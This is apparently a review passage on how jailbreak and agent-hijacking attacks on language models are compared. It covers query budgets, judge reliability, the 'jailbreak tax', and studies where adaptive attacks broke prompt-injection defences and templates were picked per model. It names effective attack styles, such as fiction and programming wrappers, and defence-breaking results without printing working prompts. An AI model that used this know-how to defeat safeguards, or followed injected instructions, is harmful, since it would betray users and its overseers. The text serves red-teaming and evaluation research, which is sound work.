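*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks with the same limit on target responses. Every response counted toward the limit, including refusals and any that an attack used for practice. The tailored attacks included PAIR and TAP, both using the small Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model. The untailored ones included sets of fixed templates and an attack that randomly changes characters in the request.

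The random attack is a useful control because it varies the prompt without tailoring it to anything. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the attack, found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. The table gives the percentage of 100 requests on which the attacks succeeded, averaged over five models from the Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and GPT-4o families.

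| Responses allowed per request | PAIR | TAP | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| 100 | 54.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 |

TAP leads at small budgets, but the random attack catches up at 30 responses and is ahead by 100. A tester could make either attack look stronger by reporting only one of these budgets. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that changing the budget and search layout reversed the ranking of a fiction wrapper and a rewriting attack.

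Fixed fiction also looks better when the number of responses is equal. A set of eight templates that nest the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 31.4% of the same requests, with at most eight responses each. That is 23 points below PAIR's rate at 100 responses, but between its rates at five and ten. The 31.4% is an average across models, with rates ranging from 4% on Llama 3.1 70B to 65% on GPT-4o. Eight templates that present the request as a programming task succeeded on 91.2%, more than TAP did with 100 responses. PAIR and TAP might have done better with a stronger attacker model. When He and colleagues switched the attacker to Mistral-7B, PAIR's rate at 100 responses rose to 62.6%, although TAP's fell slightly.

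Random repetition did much worse on newer models. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to 20 responses per request and a stricter judge, it broke 7.0% of requests on average, compared with 35.0% for TAP. Both attacks had the same number of tries, so TAP's prompts must have been more effective. The eight programming templates together broke 18.3% of requests, while TAP broke 12.7% within five responses and 20.3% within ten. Over the first eight responses or so, these fixed templates did about as well as a tailored search, even on the newer models. TAP later did better partly because it could keep writing new prompts after the templates ran out.

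Two attacks can use the same number of target responses but require different amounts of work. ReNeLLM, another attack in the comparison, rewrites a request and then places it in a ready-made scenario. On Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded on 60% of requests with one target response each, but needed 17.5 calls to the attacker model on average. PAIR needed up to 13 target responses per request to reach the same rate, but only 7.1 attacker calls on average. ReNeLLM therefore suits someone whose account might be suspended after many suspicious prompts, but someone with little computing power of their own would be better off with PAIR.

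### A comparison that would isolate tailoring

He and colleagues matched the budgets but ran each fixed template only once. PAIR and TAP also combine tailoring with feedback, so their results cannot show what tailoring contributes alone. A test designed for that purpose would give every method the same number of responses per request, say 20, from the same target at the same temperature. It would compare:

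- the plain request, sent 20 times;
- one fixed wrapper, chosen on other requests and sent 20 times;
- 20 different fixed wrappers, sent once each;
- 20 tailored prompts, written without seeing any response;
- an adaptive search that stops after 20 responses.

The gap between the 20 wrappers and the 20 tailored prompts would estimate the effect of tailoring, because both methods vary the frame and neither uses feedback. The wrappers would have to be as new to the target as the tailored prompts, or familiarity could explain the gap. The difference between the tailored prompts and the adaptive search would show what feedback adds. Comparing one repeated wrapper with 20 different ones would measure the value of variety. *Escaping Alignment* makes a similar distinction by counting new wordings separately from repeated responses to each wording.

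Comparisons of multi-turn attacks should also count every target response. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that one such attack may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget.

The results should show the success rate at every limit from one to 20 responses, since a single final figure doesn't show whether an attack usually works at once or needs every try. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that took more steps. Because this score combines how often an attack succeeds with how many steps it takes, a frequent but slow attack can get the same score as a rare but quick one. Calls to the attacker model and to any judge that guides the search belong in separate columns. In this test, the fixed wrappers would need no such calls during the attack, while the tailored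 prompts would need at least 20 attacker calls per request if the model wrote them one at a time.

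## How scoring changes the comparison

Fictional wrappers and rewritten prompts lead to different kinds of answer, so a judge can be accurate on one and unreliable on the other. That makes the comparison unfair, even when both attacks get the same number of responses.

### How a judge can favour either attack

A fictional wrapper might get the target to answer the request about lock X with a story about a burglar. In one version, the burglar opens the lock in a single vague sentence. In another, she explains every step to an apprentice. Neither story contains a refusal, but only the second gives the attacker what they asked for. A judge that flags any criminal topic will count both stories as successful jailbreaks, and a judge that treats fiction as harmless will count neither. Even a careful judge may overlook a few useful sentences in pages of dialogue.

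*Into the Gray Zone* (2026) tested an attack that draws long scholarly answers from the target. Its researchers expected judges to miss harmful claims buried in these answers too, so they extracted the core claims from each answer before scoring it. But in a check on 20 samples, judges that read the unprocessed answers tended to score them higher than people did, so burying harmful claims in a long answer doesn't always lower its score.

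A story also changes the tone of an answer, which can change a judge's rating even if the information stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the quality of answers from 1 to 10, then rate versions with the same content in a different emotional tone. A fearful tone lowered the average rating by 0.44 points with Llama 2 as the judge, 0.86 with Vicuna and 1.95 with Qwen3-8B. The models rated general quality rather than harm, so the size of the effect may not carry over to jailbreak tests.

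The main risk with rewritten prompts is that they drift from the original request. A judge can detect this only if it sees the original request, and even then it may accept an answer that merely shares the request's topic. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a request about physical assault that led to an answer about "assault on the internet", which other automated judges would count as a success. The paper also reports that the rewriting in ReNeLLM can turn a request about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft.

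These errors can reverse a ranking. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly accepts, then

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The table applies this to made-up numbers for a judge that misses successes hidden in stories and accepts answers to changed questions.

| | True rate | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Measured rate |
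|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional wrapper | 30% | 50% | 2% | 16.4% |
| Tailored prompts | 20% | 90% | 20% | 34.0% |

The less effective attack gets twice the score. A tester who knew both error rates for each attack could solve the equation for α and recover the true rates. To estimate those error rates, people would have to label a sample of responses from every attack, because the error rates may differ between attacks.

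### A score for empty jailbreaks

Many early tests counted any response without a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that this could be misleading because an "empty" jailbreak avoids a refusal but gives the attacker nothing useful. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4, but the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

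Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a judge model for three marks. The first, *r*, is 1 if the response refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The others, *s* and *c*, rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 1 to 5. The score is

*z* = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8.

If a response about lock X is fairly specific (*s* = 4) but moderately convincing (*c* = 3), it scores (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0 regardless of its other marks, and a response with the lowest marks for both specificity and convincingness also scores 0.

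The judge's instructions handle fiction quite well. A response with no specific help counts as a refusal, so the vague burglar story would score 0. The judge must also ignore irrelevant material, so the story with the apprentice could score as highly as a plain explanation. But a judge that is unsure must choose the higher mark, and a convincing but wrong answer could also score highly.

Souly and colleagues compared their score, StrongREJECT, with human ratings of 1,361 responses, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting every non-refusal as a success overestimated the human ratings by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.152 for a judge prompt from PAIR and 0.012 for StrongREJECT. PAIR and PAP were still among the most effective of the 37 attacks that they then scored on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Lenient judges therefore do not fully explain the good results of these tailored attacks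 in 2024.

### Eight attacks under three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge still matters. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list. They scored the results in three ways:

- keyword matching, which accepts any response without a listed refusal phrase;
- a classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of responses;
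- the model Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions, which accepts scores above 0.5, so *s* and *c* must add up to at least 7.

The fixed wrapper in the comparison is DeepInception, a science-fiction template that nests the request in several layers of story. The other attacks include a prefix of 20 example answers to harmful questions, a genetic search called AutoDAN, and a method that has the target model repeatedly rewrite the request. The table pools results from the three target models, so each percentage is out of 150 request-model pairs. The second column gives the number of responses per request that reached the final scoring.

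| Attack | Responses scored | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 4 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewriting | 5 | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP | 5 | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Example answers | 1 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
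| Plain request | 1 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

PAIR has more successes than DeepInception under keyword matching (137 to 99) but fewer under the Qwen3 judge (31 to 56). A tester could therefore conclude that tailoring helps or that it hurts, depending on the scoring method. DeepInception's lead under the Qwen3 judge comes from Llama 2 (30% against 8%) and Qwen3-8B (50% against 20%), while the two attacks are nearly tied on Vicuna. PAIR scored lower under this judge even though it drew up to nine responses per request, compared with one for the DeepInception wrapper.

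The fine-tuned classifier counted no DeepInception responses as successes. It may have treated stories as harmless, but Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses, so they could not say which judge was right. The error is easier to see for the translation attack, where 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

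The Qwen3 judge may also be unreliable. It gave close to full marks to most of the responses it accepted. For PAP on Vicuna, its average score was exactly 1, so the best response to each of the 50 requests got a perfect mark. It seems unlikely that a small model from 2023 answered every one perfectly. Qwen3-30B had also written the PAP prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was not an independent judge of either attack.

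#### A ranking that reversed

The same study changed the number of tries that two attacks had on Vicuna, with Qwen3 judging both versions. In the first version, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. The rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, or up to 25 responses, and succeeded on 64%. When DeepInception had five responses and the rewriting attack had one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so a 32-point lead for rewriting became a 50-point lead for the wrapper.

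Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced both the number of responses and the number of separate searches, so they cannot say how much of the fall came from each. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches would succeed on up to about 58% (1 − 0.84^5). The measured rate with five searches was 64%, so having one search instead of five could explain most of the fall. The reversal is good evidence that the ranking depends on the budget, but it doesn't show which attack produces better prompts.

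Scores for the plain requests that the researchers repeated 100 times also varied by judge. The Qwen3 judge counted half of the requests as broken, the classifier counted 80%, and keyword matching counted all of them. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

### Checking the answer against the request

Liu and colleagues give the judge a reference for each request. Before the test, a language model prepares keywords and a checklist of what a full answer must cover. The judge then checks, in order, whether the response refuses, stays on topic, is detailed enough, and is correct. A response that fails any check counts as a failed attack, and the check it fails shows why.

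They tested this method on 200 AdvBench requests, five attacks and four models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini). Five graduate students also labelled the results. A widely used GPT-4 judge overestimated the success rate by 27 percentage points on average. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, averaged over the four models.

| Attack | People | GPT-4 judge | StrongREJECT | Judge with reference |
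|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 12.0 | 31.5 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| TAP | 11.6 | 30.4 | 25.0 | 10.9 |
| DeepInception | 8.8 | 27.1 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| ReNeLLM | 17.5 | 66.1 | 30.0 | 15.9 |
| CodeChameleon | 5.8 | 37.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The GPT-4 judge raised the scores of PAIR, TAP and DeepInception by 18 to 20 points, but raised ReNeLLM's by 49. It also ranked CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, second of the five attacks, although people ranked it last. The judge's errors therefore distort some comparisons between attacks much more than others.

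PAIR scored slightly higher than DeepInception with both human raters and StrongREJECT. Its lead ranged from zero on GPT-3.5 to 6.5 points on GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite ranking using similar instructions and a different judge model. On Llama 2-7B, DeepInception scored 11% under StrongREJECT here, compared with 30% under the Qwen3 judge. The studies also differed in their requests and in how they ran PAIR, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Still, the human labels are a good reason not to treat DeepInception's lead in the October study as established.

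The automated scores for PAIR need some caution because six of the automated judges, including GPT-4 and StrongREJECT, have exactly the same PAIR rates on Vicuna as on GPT-4o-mini. This looks like a copying error, since the human rates on those two models differ.

With the reference, the judge's rates were within 1.6 points of the human rates on average. Without it, the same judge overestimated the rates for most attacks, and its average for DeepInception rose from 6.9% to 15.1%. But Liu and colleagues report only overall rates, and a judge can match the human total while accepting the wrong responses. The reference also sets a demanding standard by requiring answers to be detailed and correct. This standard suits instructions for opening a lock, but a threatening letter can do harm without containing any correct information.

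#### Reconstructing the request

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, start from the response and work backwards. Their "semantic reconstruction game" has four steps:

1. A language model reads only the response and writes down the request that its content would answer. It leaves out the setting, characters and stated motive, along with anything the response merely repeats or refuses.
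2. The model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. In five separate comparisons, the model sees the original request, the reconstruction and one decoy. It picks whichever asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
4. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

The method addresses the problems with both fiction and rewriting. If the burglar story explains how to open lock X, the reconstructed request should be for those instructions, without the burglar. If a rewritten prompt led to a general lecture on locks, the reconstructed request should be for a lecture and should not match the original.

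Davis and colleagues compared the game with a plain yes-or-no judge, using three judge models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For I-GCG, an attack that optimises a string of characters, the success rate ranged from 6% to 88% across judge models under the plain judge and from 36% to 48% under the game. PAIR's success rate ranged from 8% to 84% under the plain judge and from 64% to 86% under the game, and PAP's ranged from 0% to 64% and from 18% to 34%. The judge model also guided the attacks, so each rate comes from a separate run, and differences in the prompts may explain part of the variation. Even so, such large differences are a strong reason to use more than one judge, as Franco did with a panel of five.

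They then tested the game on the 1,361 responses that Souly and colleagues had collected human ratings for. The game's average error was 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.338 for the StrongREJECT instructions on the same small judge models. On responses from another benchmark, HarmBench, the errors were 0.224 and 0.405. But Souly and colleagues had measured an error of 0.077 for their instructions on the first set of responses with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A better judge model may help more than a better procedure, and a tester who reuses the StrongREJECT instructions with a new model can't assume they will be as accurate as they were with the original one.

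The game can also produce an accurate success rate when many of its verdicts are wrong. It counted 19% to 22% of the 1,361 responses as successes, close to the true 21%, but it missed 30% to 43% of the real successes, and about a third of the responses it accepted were failures. These errors nearly cancelled out, but they might not in a test with a different share of real successes. The game wrongly accepted more responses than the StrongREJECT instructions did in five of six comparisons, although Davis and colleagues describe it as conservative.

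#### When many responses reach the judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels. The labeled responses came from four open models under five attacks, including PAIR and the attack that makes random changes to the characters of a request. A StrongREJECT classifier had accepted all of them, but people rated 5,205 harmless and only 1,437 harmful. The paper swaps the percentages beside these counts, but its description of the scores matches the counts. On a balanced part of the data, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

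This overstates how badly judges perform on an ordinary mix of responses, because the set leaves out all the obvious refusals that the first classifier rejected. It also can't show how many real successes that classifier missed. The hard cases still matter for attacks that draw many responses, because false positives add up. The random attack could draw up to 10,000 responses per request.

The human labels follow a different standard from the one Liu and colleagues used. An answer is labelled harmful if it partly complies, even if its instructions would not work, or if it largely complies but presents the request as fiction. The same story could therefore count as a success in only one of the studies, even though people did the labelling in both.

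### What a successful answer is worth

An answer can pass an accurate grader and still be worse than what the model could have given without a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues found this in 2024 when they sent disguised requests to Dolphin, which has no safety training and so needs no jailbreak. The attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

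Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss precisely by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were correct. The tax is

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

where the accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems. PAIR's tax there reached 91%, which would leave about 8% of its answers correct. Jailbreaks that gave the model many example dialogues or simply countermanded the instruction to refuse had little or no tax. Across attacks, the tax had no clear relation to the success rate.

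Part of PAIR's tax may come from changed questions rather than poorer reasoning. If the attacker model drops or alters a number while rewriting a maths problem, the target can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also ran a version of PAIR that instructed the attacker model to leave the question unchanged and rewrite only the text around it. A request for instructions may survive rewriting better than a maths problem, since small changes in wording need not affect the answer, so the 91% is a poor estimate of PAIR's tax on harmful requests. On maths problems reworded to sound dangerous, PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

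A tester can combine the two measures by multiplying the success rate by the share of accuracy that remains. An attack that gets answers to 40% of requests but has a tax of 50% produces correct answers to about 20%, the same as a wrapper that gets answers to 20% and has no tax. The calculation assumes that the tax is the same on the requests where the attack succeeds as on the test questions.

#### Fixed wrappers on stronger models

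In May 2026, Anthropic published *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of how much fixed templates reduce a model's performance. It applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. None of them needed a language model to write the prompts. Nineteen put the question into a cipher, and the other nine used techniques such as role play and injected instructions.

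The average loss of accuracy was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Most of that 7.7% came from one benchmark on DNA cloning, where Opus lost about a quarter of its accuracy. On the other four benchmarks, its average loss was about 3.5%. Ciphers caused much of the loss on weaker models, which often failed to decode the question. The losses from role play and other techniques without a cipher were below 10% for every model except Haiku.

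Zhu and colleagues also combined each jailbreak with ten prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or telling the model to decode the question first, and kept the best result. No strategy was best in more than 20.2% of the 840 combinations of model, benchmark and jailbreak. Using a single strategy would have lowered the measured accuracy by several points on most jailbreaks. A test that fixes both the wrapper and the prompting strategy can therefore understate the quality of the answers as well as their number. Picking the best strategy requires knowing the right answers, so an attacker could not choose quite so well, but the baseline without a jailbreak had the same advantage.

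Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size, since the tax was about as high on Llama 3.1 405B as on the 8B version. The two results need not conflict. Zhu and colleagues tested no attack in which a language model rewrites the question, so their study does not show whether PAIR's tax has also fallen. A stronger target model can decode a difficult cipher but can't restore a detail that the attacker model removed. Zhu and colleagues did test an attack optimised against Anthropic's safety classifiers, and it reduced the models' accuracy on these questions very little.

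Multiple-choice questions favor role play, because the model has to end with a letter and so can't leave its answer buried in a story. Role play may lower scores more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals used tools to work through open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, and those without a cipher also caused losses of more than 10%. The researchers adapted the jailbreaks to these tasks in only one way, so an attacker who adapted them better might lose less performance.

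## Reusable attacks fitted to the target model

Most of the fixed wrappers that testers use are public, and many are years old, so their low success rates on new models don't show how well the best uniform attack can work. An attacker can also refine a single text until it succeeds against one model, then reuse it for every request.

### Hijacking an agent

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested attacks of this kind in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attempts to hijack AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file storage. The agents ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

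Hijacking is prompt injection against an agent. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim, and the attacker may want something ordinary, such as having an email sent to a certain address. A model can therefore be easy to hijack even if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test with four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each test case combines a user's legitimate task with an attacker's malicious one. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the user tasks in the workspace. On workspace tasks they had set aside, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new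 attacks also worked in the other three environments.

The attackers had fitted the attacks to the model, but they could not have tailored them to the held-out tasks, which they had not used. The attacks were also new and came from skilled people, and either fact could explain part of the gain. Running the same attacks on a second model would have helped to separate these explanations, but CAISI tested only one model.

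In jailbreak terms, the malicious task corresponds to the request, and the user's task is part of the setting. The held-out cases had new user tasks, so the rise from 11% to 81% mainly shows that an attack can still work when the setting changes. It is weaker evidence that one attack works for every malicious task. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57%. Attacks often succeeded at running a harmful script, but rarely at stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom for them.

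CAISI then made 25 attempts with each attack on these five tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have been close to 100%, so some cases must have had little or no chance of success.

### Attacks fitted to twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues fitted attacks to defences as well as to models. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. The methods were reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes to earlier attempts, gradient-based optimisation, and human attackers. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

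| Kind of defence | Tested with jailbreaks | Tested with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO: 98% | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100% | MetaSecAlign: 96%; StruQ: every case tried |
| A separate filter | – | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A check the attacker isn't meant to know about | – | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: every case tried |

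Several of these defences had looked almost perfect in static tests. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, so most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. Circuit Breakers is the method behind RR, one of the defences in the 2024 Scale AI study. In that study, PAIR succeeded against RR on 5.4% of HarmBench requests and human attackers on 51.7%. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained reached 100% on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers. The setups differed, but the contrast suggests that PAIR's low score was due more to PAIR's weakness as an attack than to the strength of the defence.

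The paper is less clear about whether its attacks can be reused. Some of the successful injections it prints mention people, files or tools from a single scenario, so they were fitted to that scenario as well as to the defence. The attack on Data Sentinel is closer to reusable, because the attacker model was rewarded for average performance across inputs.

The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time once it had the paper and the code. As a rough estimate, then, most of the success didn't depend on knowing the defence.

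Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure is a form of union coverage, since one success by anyone was enough. It therefore doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the search, and the two sides had unequal numbers of attempts. Still, the search missed attacks that people found, so even the adaptive rates in the table are not upper limits.

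### One template in 21 scenarios

A later competition provides more direct evidence about reuse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to trigger a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

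The researchers searched the successful attacks for near-duplicates. They used a language model to represent each attack's meaning as a list of 768 numbers, linked attacks with very similar numbers, and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 versions of one template, all from the same participant. With only small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. No other group covered more than eight scenarios, so templates this versatile were rare.

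The figure of 21 out of 41 counts every scenario where any version of the template worked on any model. It is not a success rate, because the grouping used only successful attacks. How often the template failed, and therefore its average strength, is unknown. Participants could also see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so they could reuse the template by changing a few words to fit each scenario.

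#### From strong models to weak ones

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a weakness many models share, while simpler attacks also work on weaker models. CAISI, a partner in the study, also highlights this one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. But differences between scenarios may explain part of the pattern. In the main rounds, participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If those 13 were easy on every model, attacks from them would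 transfer well whatever their quality. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenarios would test this. Participants could also reuse a successful attack on other models during the competition, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found a similar pattern in jailbreak conversations written for individual requests. When they replayed conversations developed on a 20B or 70B model against an 8B model, 24% earned the highest harm score. When they replayed conversations from smaller models against gpt-oss-120B, only 2% to 4% did. A tester who develops a reusable attack on a weak model because it is cheap to query may therefore badly underestimate how vulnerable a strong one is.

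### Choosing a template for each model

An attacker can fit an attack to a model without writing anything new. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) studied how well an attacker with no expertise could choose among 70 known jailbreaks. They tested 15 open models, using 9,036 harmful requests for practice and 1,239 others for the final test.

Their method treats the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. In outline:

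1. Every jailbreak starts with the same chance of selection.
2. For each practice request, the program picks one jailbreak, sends the prompt and records whether a judge counts the response as a success.
3. It then makes successful jailbreaks more likely to come up again.
4. After the practice requests, it stops learning and uses its preferences on the test requests.

The attacker's "regret" measures how much a better choice could have gained:

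regret = ASR of the best single jailbreak − ASR of the learned choice,

with both rates measured on the test requests. The best single jailbreak is the one that did best on the practice requests. The method therefore aims to do as well as the best uniform attack for a particular model. Its simplest versions ignore the content of the request.

On gpt-oss-20b, one such version succeeded on 49% of the test requests without being tailored to each one. One of the strongest general jailbreaks, from the same public collection, succeeded on 6%, even though it averaged 73% across the 15 models. A tester who picked the general jailbreak for its average would have concluded that gpt-oss-20b was quite safe.

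The plain requests already succeeded 44% of the time on average across the models, so the absolute rates should be read with some caution. But that baseline can't explain a 43-point gap between two ways of choosing a jailbreak, both tested on the same model and requests.

The choice also carried over to new subjects. The requests came from six fields, including finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. When the researchers left one field out of the practice set and tested only on that field, average success changed by at most about 6 points. The program apparently learned about the models rather than the subjects in the practice set.

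Some versions of the method receive a numerical summary of the request's text and can learn to prefer different jailbreaks for different requests. One of them, SquareCB, averaged 54.1% in the test with a missing field, compared with 84.6% for the best simple method that ignored the request. This is not good evidence that the fit between jailbreak and request is unimportant, because the summary may have left out whatever makes a jailbreak suit a request, or the learning method may have used the summary badly. Shukla and colleagues say that they don't fully understand the result.

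An attacker may not need a bandit method at all. With the same number of target responses, a tester could try each of the 70 jailbreaks on about 129 practice requests and keep the one with the highest success rate. The standard error of each rate would be at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 129) ≈ 4.4 points,

which is precise enough to tell 49% from 6%. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests can mislead this simpler approach. They give an order for Llama-3.1-70B that led it to a jailbreak with a 5.1% success rate, while the bandit method reached 67.2%. However, they had deliberately looked for a misleading order. A tester who shuffles the requests would be very unlikely to meet one like it.

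A jailbreak that works well on one model often works well on related models. Preferences learned on Gemma 3 12B succeeded on 87% of requests when applied to the 27B version, two percentage points less than preferences learned on the larger model itself. But preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on just 21% in a small test on Grok, a commercial model from another company. Shukla and colleagues did not try to learn preferences on Grok directly, so the low rate could be because the preferences suit Grok poorly or because Grok resists all of the jailbreaks.

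#### When only one model is worth a different choice

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compare using one template for all models with choosing a template for each model. They reanalysed a published set of hijacking tests on five models, measuring how often each model remarked on the injected instructions. For both approaches, they chose templates using half of the repeated runs and compared the results on the other half.

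Choosing a template for each model lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 flagged the attack from 22.6% to 3.0%. It made no difference on the other four models, because the general template was already the one they flagged least. Averaged over all five models, the rate fell by only about 4 percentage points. The attacker had between three and six templates to choose from for each model, so a larger collection might have shown a greater benefit.

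The comparison also measures how often models recognize an attack, not how often the attack succeeds. A model that doesn't mention an attack may still decline to carry it out. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the attacker's gain in success depended on how they weighted the test configurations, so the 19.6-point drop in flagging doesn't mean that 19.6 more attacks per hundred succeed.

### A mostly fixed attack that outscored PAIR

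In *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026), He and Li reported a static attack that succeeded on 81.6% of requests on average across seven models and two lists of requests, compared with 23.1% for PAIR. This seems to contradict the idea that generic attacks are weak, though the attack is less uniform than the word "static" suggests.

The attack opens with about 9,000 tokens that stay the same for every request and make up most of the text. It then has two stages, and a language model writes a new intermediate text for each request. The target model writes this text in one version, and GPT-4o writes it in the stronger version. The attack isn't adaptive, because it never revises a prompt after a failure. But part of the target's input is specific to the request, so the attack falls somewhere between a fixed wrapper and a tailored prompt.

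Comparing the two versions shows how much the changing part can matter. The table gives the average percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, for the five largest models. Many-shot, another static attack, puts 256 example exchanges before the request.

| Target model | Target writes the changing text | GPT-4o writes it | PAIR | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 34.5 | 79.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
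| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.0 | 83.5 | 13.5 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5 | 79.0 | 17.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.5 | 87.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.5 | 76.5 | 22.0 | 2.5 |

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the writer of the intermediate text raised the success rate from 0.5% to 79%. Both versions used the same fixed opening, so it can't explain the difference. On Kimi-K2.5, the target's own text worked better, so the best choice of writer depended on the target model.

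He and Li also gave PAIR a smaller budget than it had in its original tests, with three streams of five rounds, or up to 15 responses per request instead of 90. PAIR succeeds mostly in its first two rounds, and three streams produce only three first drafts. They reduced the budget to bring PAIR's token use closer to that of the other attacks, but it still used about 1.5 to 7 times as many tokens. They report that using PAIR's original settings on some of the models did not change the overall pattern of results.

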